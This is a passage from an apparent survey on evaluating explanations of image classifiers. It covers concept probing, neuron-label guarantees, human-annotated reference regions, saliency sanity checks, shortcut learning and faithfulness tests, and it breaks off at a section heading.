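A concept's base rate is the share of images that contain it. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images (roughly 1,200) and 0.5% of ADE20k images (roughly 100). The method that fits the weighted sums penalises large weights, so a concept needs to improve the fit on many images to be included. This makes "dog" unlikely to be included when the method uses ADE20k.

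Base rates can't fully explain why the top concepts change with the dataset. Chairs are about equally common in the two datasets (16.7% and 13.5%), yet "chair" is a top concept for "legislative chamber" only with ADE20k. The pictures also differ. Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or animal on a bed and little of the room, while those in ADE20k show the whole room.

Concept activation vectors also changed with the dataset. For each of 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector on ADE20k and another on Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087 (the main text gives 0.078). Two random directions in the layer's 512-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero. For "sofa", the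 similarity was −0.009, although both vectors had an AUC above 0.9.

Two vectors can both detect a concept well and still point in unrelated directions when several activations carry the same information. Suppose two activations are both 1 when there is a sofa and 0 when there isn't. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both detect sofas perfectly, but their similarity is 0. If the gradient of the "living room" score is (2, −1), the sensitivity to "sofa" is 2 with the first vector and −1 with the second. A researcher would conclude that sofas count for "living room" or against it, depending on which vector the probe dataset produced. Training two vectors on separate halves of one dataset would show how much of the difference comes from changing the dataset and how much from the choice of individual images.

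Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. To measure the resemblance, they replaced the classifier's last layer with a new one and trained it on the probe images to reproduce the original answers. The new layer matched 75.7% of them on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, though Pascal's lower figure may be partly due to its smaller size. For a concept bottleneck model probed with bird photographs from the dataset it was trained on, the new layer matched 89.3%. The new layer can use everything the network computes, so an explanation restricted to labelled concepts should do no better.

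### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining a prediction of "bathroom" by the concept "toilet" suggests that the network recognises the toilet and infers the bathroom from it. This is less believable if toilets are harder for a network to recognise than bathrooms.

To compare them, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each concept on a standard network's features. They scored each classifier by average precision, adjusted as if every concept were equally common. Without the adjustment, rare concepts would look harder to learn than they are, because a few false alarms can outnumber the real examples.

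The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for scene categories. For birds, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. In a published method's explanations of ten scene categories, at least one of the five most important concepts for each category was harder to learn than the category itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".

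The comparison favours the categories because the scene classifier was trained end to end to recognise them, while the concepts were learned from existing features. A category can also be easier to learn than any of its parts, since several weak clues can add up to a confident answer. Low learnability is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation, but it doesn't refute it. High learnability isn't sufficient for a good explanation either, as Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the most learnable concept in the explanation of "indoor store" was "shanties".

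### How many concepts people can use

The same paper includes a study with 125 online participants. They saw a photograph and a list of concepts, ticked the ones they could find, and used the resulting scores to guess which of four scenes the classifier had chosen. Another group saw example images for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people found | Correct predictions | Median time per image |
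|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Longer lists of concepts took more time and led people to overlook more of them, but didn't make the predictions noticeably worse. The concepts also gave little advantage over example images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts, based mainly on a separate question about which explanation length participants preferred. After seeing how often explanations of different lengths matched the classifier, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list. Even so, 32 is far below the 112 concepts in the usual bird models and the more than one thousand in Network Dissection.

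### What a probe dataset can guarantee

A probe dataset is a sample, so a score computed on it is an estimate. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) worked out how far that estimate can be from the score over the whole population of images from which the sample came. They point out that labelling a unit is like training in reverse, because it searches for a concept that matches a given unit rather than a network that matches given labels. Results from learning theory therefore apply to labelling too.

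Let $C$ be the list of candidate concepts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept's measured score is within a margin $r$ of its true score:

$$\max_{c \in C}\,\big|\widehat{\text{sim}}(f,c) - \text{sim}(f,c)\big| \le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

The chosen label's true score is then at most $2r$ below that of the best label on the list. The margin depends on the metric. In the table, $n$ is the number of images, $\rho$ is the concept's base rate, and $u$ is the number of images that activate the unit, show the concept, or both. The AUC is the chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more than an image without it.

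| Metric | Margin $r(\delta)$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ | 0.02 |
| AUC | $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2\rho(1-\rho)n)}$ | 0.73 |
| IoU | $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2u)}$ | 0.10 |

The examples assume 10,000 images, a list of 1,198 concepts and 95% confidence. The unit is active on 500 images, and the concept is in 10 images, 9 of which activate the unit. The AUC guarantee rules out almost no values, because only 10 images show the concept. The IoU is 9/501, or 0.018, so a margin of 0.10 is also too wide to be much use. Four times as many images would halve each margin. Lengthening the list to 20,000 concepts would widen the margins by only 12%.

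Accuracy has the smallest margin, but this doesn't make it the best metric. In the example, the label nearly always coincides with the unit's activity and has an accuracy of 0.951, but an equally rare label that never coincides with it would get 0.949. The difference is less than a tenth of the margin, so the guarantee can't be used to distinguish the two labels.

The guarantees assume that the list of concepts is finite and that the images are drawn independently from one population. They hold only for other images from that population, so a guarantee obtained with ADE20k doesn't apply to Pascal. Network Dissection computes IoU over pixels, and neighbouring pixels are not independent, so counting each pixel as a separate observation would make the margin look far too small. The paper's guarantee of "faithfulness" means that the similarity between concept and activation is high. It doesn't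 show whether the classifier's output depends on the unit.

To measure how stable a unit's label is, Yan and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original by picking images at random with replacement. They labelled the unit on each dataset and counted how often each label came up. With Network Dissection, the most frequent label came up in an average of 79% of the runs for a ResNet-50, 91% for a vision transformer and 28% for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. With CLIP-Dissect, which uses a vision-language model in place of human labels, the averages were 67%, 51% and 54%, respectively.

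They then report a set of labels instead of a single one, adding the most frequent labels until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs. A theorem gives a minimum probability that the set contains the right concept. It assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by some amount $\Delta$. For accuracy, the chance that a single run picks the wrong label is at most

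$$p = 2|C|\,e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

With 10,000 images and 1,198 concepts, a lead of 0.05 gives $p$ = 0.009. A lead of 0.02 gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing, and near-synonyms such as "hill" and "mountain" could easily be that close. The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, but they all reuse the same images, so a quirk of the original dataset would affect most of them. Resampling measures how much a label depends on which images happened to be included, but it can't reveal a disagreement like "pool table" and "horse", which only appeared when Ramaswamy and colleagues changed the dataset.

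### Labels from a segmentation model

Few datasets have outlines for hundreds of concepts, so researchers often probe a classifier with unsuitable images. When La Rosa and Gilpin probed a classifier of bird species with ADE20k, the best matches for its strongest activations included two concepts irrelevant to telling birds apart, "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (IoU 0.22).

One solution is to label the images with a segmentation model. The user supplies any images and any list of concepts, and the model assigns each pixel to the concept that fits best. The search for formulas then proceeds as before. For the bird classifier, the user could supply bird photographs and a list of species, colours and body parts. In one study, 100 participants rated how many of the concepts in an explanation were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The average was 4.30 for explanations produced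 this way and 1.51 for those based on ADE20k.

La Rosa and Gilpin tested whether explanations get worse when machine labels replace human ones. They compared both kinds of label on the same ADE20k images, using 512 units of a scene classifier, and found no significant loss of quality. For the strongest activations, the average IoU was slightly higher with machine labels, and participants rated the two kinds of explanation about equally.

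The two approaches had similar scores, but they shared only 56% of their concepts for the strongest activations, compared with 86% for the weakest. Some of the differences are trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what is probably the same device. Others are mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled upright tanks as arcade machines. La Rosa and Gilpin also found that 19% of the concepts had little or no overlap with their counterparts in the images that activated the unit, so these explanations differed in content.

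Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested a more specific weakness. They edited photographs so that an object kept its outline but suggested a wrong name, then asked segmentation models to outline the wrong thing. A suitcase got a giraffe pattern, and the prompt was "giraffe". A teddy bear sat in snow, and the prompt was "polar bear". An aeroplane turned into a cloud of the same shape, and the prompt was "real airplane". The correct response is to outline nothing. The table shows how often the models accepted the wrong name, over 2,146 images:

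| Model | Misleading surface | Misleading setting | Changed material | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| YOLO-World | 18.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 94.5% |
| SAM 3 with a check by GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% | 13.5% |

In nearly all of SAM 3's errors, the mask matched the object reasonably well, so a well-fitting mask is no evidence that the name is right. Adding a language model to check the result reduced errors overall but increased them for misleading settings.

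These rates would be lower on ordinary photographs, because Liang and colleagues designed the edits to mislead and kept only 4.4% of them. La Rosa and Gilpin's model also chooses between names on a list, so it can pick "teddy bear" over "polar bear" if both are listed. But such errors may not lower the agreement score. If a segmentation model calls any bear in the snow a polar bear, and a unit in the classifier responds to bears in the snow, the unit will get the label "polar bear" with a high IoU, and the score won't show that both rely on the snow.

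### Missing labels and missing words

Human annotators make a different kind of error by leaving objects unlabelled. The "lamp" unit in the Network Dissection example had an IoU of 0.125. If annotators had overlooked half of the lamps, and the unit responded equally to all of them, the same unit would have an IoU of only 0.077, because its responses to the unlabelled lamps would count as false positives.

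A concept can also be missing from the vocabulary. La Rosa and Gilpin found a unit that seemed to respond to shop windows, for which ADE20k has no label. The search had returned "trade name" and its synonyms, with an IoU of 0.093. When they added the missing concepts to the list and generated new masks, the explanation included them and the IoU rose. This repair takes little work with a segmentation model, whereas human annotators would have to go through all the images again. Someone still has to look at the unit's images and think of the right word. La Rosa and Gilpin also note that current segmentation models cannot segment some of the visual patterns that units respond to.

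*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probes can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for. Scoring a unit against a list of labelled concepts has the same limit, so a low score for every concept may mean that the unit has no clear meaning or that its meaning isn't on the list.

### Regions that people choose

An object mask marks where the object is, but not which parts help people recognise it. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) collected that information with an online game called ClickMe. The player is shown a photograph and its category, and paints over the parts most informative for recognising the object. A neural network tries to name the object from the painted parts alone. The round ends when the network names the object correctly or after seven seconds, and faster rounds earn more points.

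The ClickMe game drew 1,235 players, who produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs, or about 2.4 per photograph. For animals, players mostly painted the face. For other objects, they favoured the front and distinctive parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) contrasts these maps with segmentation masks, which cover the whole object. If a classifier recognises dogs by their faces, its explanation could therefore match the ClickMe map closely but have a low IoU with the dog's segmentation mask.

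Linsley and colleagues also tested whether the painted parts are enough for people to recognise what a picture shows. They flashed partly hidden pictures at 120 participants, who had about half a second to decide whether each showed an animal. People reached their best performance when they could see the most important 40% of the ClickMe region, which was 6% of the picture. A second group, which saw regions that attract attention when people have no task, needed the full picture to reach its best performance. The ClickMe maps are therefore better evidence of what people use than masks are, though the test covered only the distinction between animals and other things.

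Fel and colleagues, who had used these maps to compare classifiers with people, also trained networks to match the maps. Their method, the neural harmonizer, penalizes differences between the network's gradient map and the human map at several resolutions, counting only the areas that are more important than average. For a vision transformer, agreement with the human maps rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the agreement between people, and accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%.

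A high score is expected after such training, so another experiment by Fel and colleagues is more informative. It tested whether people and classifiers use the important parts of a picture similarly, which they may not do even when they look at the same parts. The researchers showed 199 people pictures with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible, recorded how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels appeared, and did the same with the classifiers. The more accurate ordinary classifiers tended to be less like people on this test. The harmonised classifiers were more like people, although their training had not rewarded this. This is evidence that matching the maps changed how the networks use the picture, not only how their gradient maps look.

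### Predicted ratings

People's ratings of explanations can also serve as the reference, without any labelled regions. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected such ratings in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*. In their dataset, PASTA, 24 annotators gave 633,000 ratings to explanations from 20 methods. They answered six questions: whether the explanation matches how they would explain the category, whether it can be trusted, whether it is easy to understand, whether people from different backgrounds would understand it, and (in two versions) how much it changes when the image changes. Annotators preferred saliency maps to lists of concepts on every question except one of the two about changed images.

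Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a model to predict the ratings, so that others could score new explanations without recruiting annotators. A vision-language model converts the explanation into a list of numbers, either from the heatmap laid over the photograph or from a sentence that lists the concepts. A small network then predicts a rating from these numbers and the category. The predictions are a rough substitute for human ratings. For the question about how the annotator would explain the category, predictions from the best version had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common human rating. A single annotator's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with it, though this figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own rating counted towards the most common one. For ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand, the correlations were 0.25 for the predictions and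 0.72 for a single annotator.

The PASTA score measures plausibility and can't measure faithfulness, because the scoring model has no access to the classifier itself. If two classifiers give the same answer and heatmap for a photograph, they get the same score, even if the heatmap misrepresents one of them. When Kazmierczak and colleagues chose heatmaps purely for their predicted rating, the resulting maps were large, and they added some areas to the original explanation and removed others. They also didn't consistently cover the whole object, which suggests that overlap with an object mask is a poor guide even to which explanations people like.

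## Why a high score need not mean correct reasoning

When a classifier answers "boat" and its saliency map falls almost entirely on the boat, it is tempting to conclude that the classifier reasoned correctly. That conclusion depends on three assumptions:

1. The map is faithful, so the classifier really used the pixels that the map marks.
2. The reference region contains all the valid evidence and nothing else.
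3. A classifier that uses the region uses it properly, for example by recognising the shape of a boat and not just the colour of its hull.

An agreement score only compares a map with a label. It can't test these assumptions, so it can be high even when any one of them is false.

### Evidence outside the region

The brain scans used by Akter and colleagues illustrate the problem with reference regions. The dataset has 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, each with one of three types of tumour, which radiologists outlined. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 94.9% of the pituitary tumours correctly. Yet its Grad-CAM map peaked inside the tumour in only 7.1% of these scans, and just 3.2% of the map's importance fell there.

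The map could still be right. Earlier research on the same dataset, cited by Akter and colleagues, found that the scan outside the tumour is enough to predict the tumour's type, through clues such as anatomy and the way the slices were selected. Anatomy can be valid evidence because a tumour's position helps to identify its type. The pituitary gland, for example, sits at the base of the brain. Slice selection is a shortcut, because another hospital may select slices differently. Both kinds of evidence lie outside the outline, so a faithful map of either would get a low score, like the heatmaps that marked the water around a boat.

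### A shortcut inside the object

Suppose every apple in the training data is red and no other fruit is. A classifier could learn to label an image "apple" whenever it detects red. Its explanation map would highlight the red area, which is the apple, and could reach an IoU of 1 while being perfectly faithful to the classifier. The classifier would still fail on green apples and mistake a tomato for an apple. The map shows where the classifier found its evidence, but not whether it used the apple's colour or its shape. To find out, someone has to change the colour and keep the shape.

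Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a dataset that includes a shortcut of this kind. They placed pictures of ten types of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three clues to the type: a coloured square in the corner, a matching kind of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The square and the background lie outside the clothing, but the colour cast covers the clothing too. A map that falls entirely on a shirt would get the highest score whether the classifier used the shirt's shape or its tint.

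They therefore measured what the classifier depends on without using a map. They tested it on images that showed only the clothing and on images that contained only the shortcut, and took the difference in accuracy:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

A classifier that is right on 70% of the clothing-only images and 40% of the shortcut-only images has $\Phi$ = 0.3. As the colour cast became a more reliable clue in training, the classifiers relied more on it and less on the clothing. Measuring $\Phi$ requires images in which the experimenter can separate the clothing from the colour cast, which is seldom possible with ordinary photographs.

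### Maps that follow edges

A map can match an object without depending on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector has no access to a classifier, yet its output looks very similar to some saliency maps. On a white digit against a black background, it would mark only the digit's outline and so do well on several agreement scores.

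They proposed a parameter-randomisation check to find saliency methods with the same fault:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the learned weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back towards the first.
3. Recompute the map after each step and measure how similar it is to the original.

If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. A related check compares the trained network with one trained on shuffled labels, which has to memorise its training images because the labels no longer relate to them.

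Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both checks. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which uses those maps, also failed. For Integrated Gradients, when the comparison kept the plus and minus signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the last layers were random. When the comparison ignored the signs, the maps stayed similar, and a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, so the image can remain visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

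Grad-CAM's result also depends on the similarity measure. Adebayo and colleagues count it as passing, but on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, its maps changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed.

### Disputes over the randomisation check

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some sanity-check failures come from the images. If a digit is the only thing in a picture, a random network may also respond mainly to the digit. The maps from the trained and random networks would then be alike, and both could be correct.

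They tested this on pictures that combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop's map for the trained network marked the espresso, while its map for a random network marked both objects. Their evidence is a set of example maps, but it is enough to show that Guided Backprop doesn't always ignore what the network has learned. This result doesn't make the method safe to rely on for ordinary photographs, because someone who sees the same map from both networks can't tell whether both maps are right or the method is insensitive to the network.

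The check can also reward bad maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. A method that outputs random noise produces maps with no covariance, so this factor is close to 0 and the method appears to respond very strongly to randomisation. Plain gradients are noisy, which probably accounts for part of their good result.

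Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the later layers are random. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, the later layers can't either, so the grass should stay unimportant. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers carry the original signal past the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers in such a network, the class scores before and after were often still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too.

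*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two ways to repair the check. The first reduces the effect of noise by sampling. The second replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes once every weight is random. The paper reports that both versions are more reliable than the original, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops them further.

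Researchers still use the original check, and its result can depend heavily on how they measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in explanation map. After full randomisation, the top 10% of patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Yet the two maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own looks like a clear failure. The built-in map is smooth and never negative, and any two maps like that tend to have a high cosine similarity.

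*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a network and found that maps from a method called SplitLRP still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the original maps. Those layers turn features into categories, so a map that does not depend on them can hardly explain why the network chose one category over another. A correlation this high is good evidence against a method, but a low one shows only that the map depends on the network in some way.

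### A matching neuron with no effect on the answer

A unit's label can be accurate even though the unit has no influence on the classifier's output. Suppose the next layer computes a weighted sum of activations,

$$z = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

and unit 7 is active mainly on wheels, with an IoU of 0.3. If $w_7$ is 0 everywhere in the next layer, and the unit has no other connections, the classifier would give the same answers without it. The IoU would still be 0.3, because its formula contains the unit's activations and the human labels but none of the weights that lead out of the unit.

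A unit can also have large outgoing weights and no effect. For example, if two units have identical activations and outgoing weights of 2 and −2, their contributions always cancel.

Researchers can directly test whether a classifier uses a unit by ablation, which means setting the unit's activation to 0 and recording how the output changes. But ablation can miss a concept the classifier relies on when several units carry the same information. If the next layer responds when either of two wheel units is active, removing one changes nothing, even though the classifier depends on wheels. Removing both would reveal this, but the experimenter has to know which units carry the same information.

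### Training for consistent maps

Akter and colleagues tried an extra training objective on the brain scans, which rewards Grad-CAM maps that move with the scan when someone flips or crops it. It raised the share of maps that peaked inside the tumour from 27% to 36%, and the share of importance inside the tumour from 11.2% to 18.0%. Accuracy changed little, from 93.6% to 94.9%. Training did not use the radiologists' outlines, so the classifier could not learn to match them directly.

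The maps shifted towards the tumours for all three tumour types, although 82% of the importance still lay outside them. The insertion, deletion and region-removal tests disagreed about whether the maps became more faithful. A map that moves with the picture can still mark the same shortcut every time, so there was no strong reason to expect a gain in faithfulness.

Akter and colleagues used one dataset, one type of network and one random seed, and they did not measure whether the maps became more consistent. They conclude only that researchers should measure consistency, overlap with the tumour and faithfulness separately.

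### Training towards the score

Several of the studies described earlier trained directly on human labels, so we should expect high scores. Faruqui and Dubey, for example, penalised chest X-ray classifiers when the Grad-CAM map fell outside radiologists' boxes, and they describe the result as better "spatial faithfulness".

A high score after such training is weaker evidence of good reasoning because a bad classifier has become more likely to get one. By Bayes' rule,

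$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{high})}{P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{high})} = \frac{P(\text{high} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{high} \mid \text{shortcut})} \times \frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{shortcut})}$$

Suppose that half of all classifiers are sound and half use a shortcut, and that 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the shortcut ones get a high score. A high score then raises the probability that a classifier is sound from 50% to 80%. If training on the score raises the two rates to 95% and 85%, a high score raises the probability only to 53%. These numbers are invented, but a high score becomes weaker evidence whenever training raises the rate for shortcut classifiers by a larger factor than the rate for sound ones. Dembinsky and colleagues connect this effect to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim for it.

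In their clothing experiments, they compared two ways of using the same object masks in training. One corrects the importance map, by penalising importance outside the clothing or by matching the map to the mask. The other changes the training images, for example by adding images of the clothing with the background removed. They tested the classifiers on images in which the shortcut no longer matched the clothing.

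Correcting the map raised the share of importance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Changing the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but affected the maps less. Even these gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of each training objective based on accuracy on the same kind of test. Removing the background worked best against the coloured square and the strongly matching backgrounds, but did little against the colour cast, which stays on the clothing.

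The improvement in the maps also depended on how the researchers computed them. They had trained on plain gradients, and the improvement was clearest for plain gradients and two closely related methods. Maps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which all measure how the output changes when parts of the input are hidden or altered, improved less, and less consistently. Scoring a trained classifier with an explanation method unrelated to the one used in training is therefore an easy precaution.

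In one case, the maps appeared to exaggerate a real improvement in the classifier. Combining both kinds of training made a classifier rely less on the coloured square and more on the clothing, and its maps moved to the clothing as well. But the maps scored worse than before on a faithfulness test that alters the image. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had changed the maps more than the classifier's behaviour.

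They say correcting maps can still help when the target region comes from knowledge of what causes the outcome. Their example is a study that trained a network to find the tip of a crack in a material, using the calculated stress around the tip as the target.

### Heatmaps that someone has made to look right

A classifier's owner may also want its heatmaps to suggest better reasoning than the classifier uses. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) altered ImageNet classifiers so that their heatmaps highlighted regions the researchers had chosen, which lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Sarpong and Commey treat such manipulation as a well-documented weakness of saliency methods.

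Passing a randomisation check does not protect an explanation method from manipulation. Heo and colleagues fooled Grad-CAM, among other methods, although it had passed the checks of Adebayo and colleagues. Those checks test whether a method responds to a network's weights, and Heo and colleagues had changed the weights. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) proposes an explanation method that stayed fairly stable on manipulated networks, while gradient-based methods did much worse. An auditor who can run the classifier can also test its behaviour without relying on the maps, for example on images without the suspected shortcut.

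### What agreement is good for

Comparing maps with human labels is still useful because it can help identify bad reasoning, which faithfulness tests can't do. A map that correctly shows a classifier using a coloured square is faithful and should score highly on a faithfulness test. Dembinsky and colleagues think this is why some maps scored so well before any corrective training. Judging the classifier's reasoning to be bad requires knowing that the square is not clothing, and object masks provide that information.

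A low agreement score is therefore a good reason to investigate. The digits with coloured squares showed that nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance. Domain experts can then judge whether the evidence outside the region is valid, as the dermatologist did with the skin-lesion classifier. This approach works best for shortcuts that occupy their own part of the image, and will usually miss a colour cast.

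The score is also more informative when it was not used in training and when other checks support it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) reports localisation, deletion and insertion, and weight randomisation tests for each method it compares, because a method could do well on localisation, deletion and insertion while being largely independent of the classifier.

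### Damaged images in deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests need no human labels, but their reliance on damaged images can distort the results. The scores for the ordinary brain-tumour classifier, separated by tumour type, suggest how much this can matter:

| Test | Meningioma | Glioma | Pituitary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
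| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.91 |

The maps are most faithful for meningiomas and least faithful for pituitary tumours by the insertion test, but the reverse is true by the deletion test. This could simply be because the classifier tends to answer "meningioma" when most of a scan is missing. The probability of meningioma would then be high from the start of the insertion test and stay high until the end of the deletion test, whatever order the map put the pixels in. An insertion area of 0.96 fits this, because the average can be that high only if the probability was already high when very little of the scan was visible. Akter and colleagues don't report results for a random order of pixels, which would show how much of each score comes from the map.

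Retraining the network is one way to address the problem of damaged images. The ROAR test ("remove and retrain") deletes the pixels that the maps rank highest from every training image, then trains a new network on the result. If the maps were right, the new network should be much less accurate. The test takes a lot of computing and can evaluate only a saliency method as a whole, not the map of a single image.

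### When faithfulness tests disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, were among the first to test the metrics used to evaluate saliency methods. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on a small network that classified 86% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They deleted pixels from most to least important or in the reverse order, and replaced them with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. These choices affected the results considerably.

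They also asked whether a test ranks the saliency methods in the same order on every image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which psychologists use to compare human raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are no more alike than random ones. Tomsett and colleagues found that the tests could be unreliable for individual images, and that different tests did not seem to measure the same property. The evidence comes from one small network, but later work has found similar conflicts. In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, which replaced patches of the image with blurred ones, Guided Backprop clearly beat plain gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation check.

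*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such conflicts can occur without measurement error. Two of the criteria it examines are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is how far the class score falls when only the marked features remain, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when only those features are removed. A good explanation has a low value for sufficiency and a high value for comprehensiveness.

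Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of "boat" when parts of a picture are visible:

| Visible parts | Probability of "boat" |
|---|---|
| Sail, hull and water | 0.90 |
| Sail only | 0.60 |
| Hull only | 0.30 |
| Hull and water | 0.85 |
| Sail and water | 0.65 |

Suppose one explanation marks the sail and another marks the hull. The sail scores better on sufficiency, because the probability falls by 0.30 when only the sail is kept and by 0.60 when only the hull is kept. The hull scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the probability by 0.25, while removing the sail lowers it by only 0.05. The sail is the better clue by itself, but the hull and water together can replace it, so both results describe the classifier correctly. Insertion tests resemble sufficiency and deletion tests resemble comprehensiveness, so they can disagree for the same reason.

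Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Testing for it requires deciding what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can settle some of these choices. Users should test sufficiency if they want to know whether the sail alone is enough for the classifier, and comprehensiveness if they want to know what would happen without the sail.

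Choosing a suitable test doesn't show that it measures what it should. Tomsett and colleagues point out that showing this would require images for which the correct saliency map is already known. They tried to generate such images by rule, but succeeded only for very simple networks, and the results did not carry over to the larger network they wanted to study.

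## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Nobody knows in advance which pixels of an ordinary photograph a classifier uses, so a poor match between a saliency map and a labelled region has several possible causes. Researchers can rule some of them out by building a task in which a known part of the image should determine the answer, training a network on it, and checking whether the explanations highlight that part.

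A network may not use the evidence that an experimenter plants in its training images. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore distinguish what determines the label in the data from what determines the network's output. If every photograph of a cat has "cat" written under it, both the animal and the word predict the label, and the network could have learned to use either. A faithful explanation must describe what the network learned, so the experimenter must show that the network relies on the planted evidence. One way is to remove the evidence and measure how the output changes, or to add it to images where it doesn't belong. Another is to leave no other useful clue in the images and check that the network can still solve the task.

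### Captions of varying reliability

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption at the bottom. They trained one network on images whose captions always named the right category, and three others on images where they had replaced some or all of the captions with random words.

Each network was run on photographs without captions, where its accuracy should stay high if it had learned to use the picture and fall if it had learned to use the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores for the picture followed the same pattern, staying high for cabs and rising for cucumbers.

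They then showed saliency maps from two of the networks to 50 online workers, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The maps came from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

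The known answer is less certain for the network with perfect captions. Its high accuracy without captions shows that the picture is enough, but the caption might be enough too. The answer is more secure for the network with random captions, because using them would not have improved its accuracy. Even then, the workers saw no clear difference in importance between the picture and the caption for cabs. The 52% also depends on how well people read heatmaps. Adding up the importance that falls on the caption might have shown a difference between the networks that the workers missed.

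### Questions about synthetic scenes

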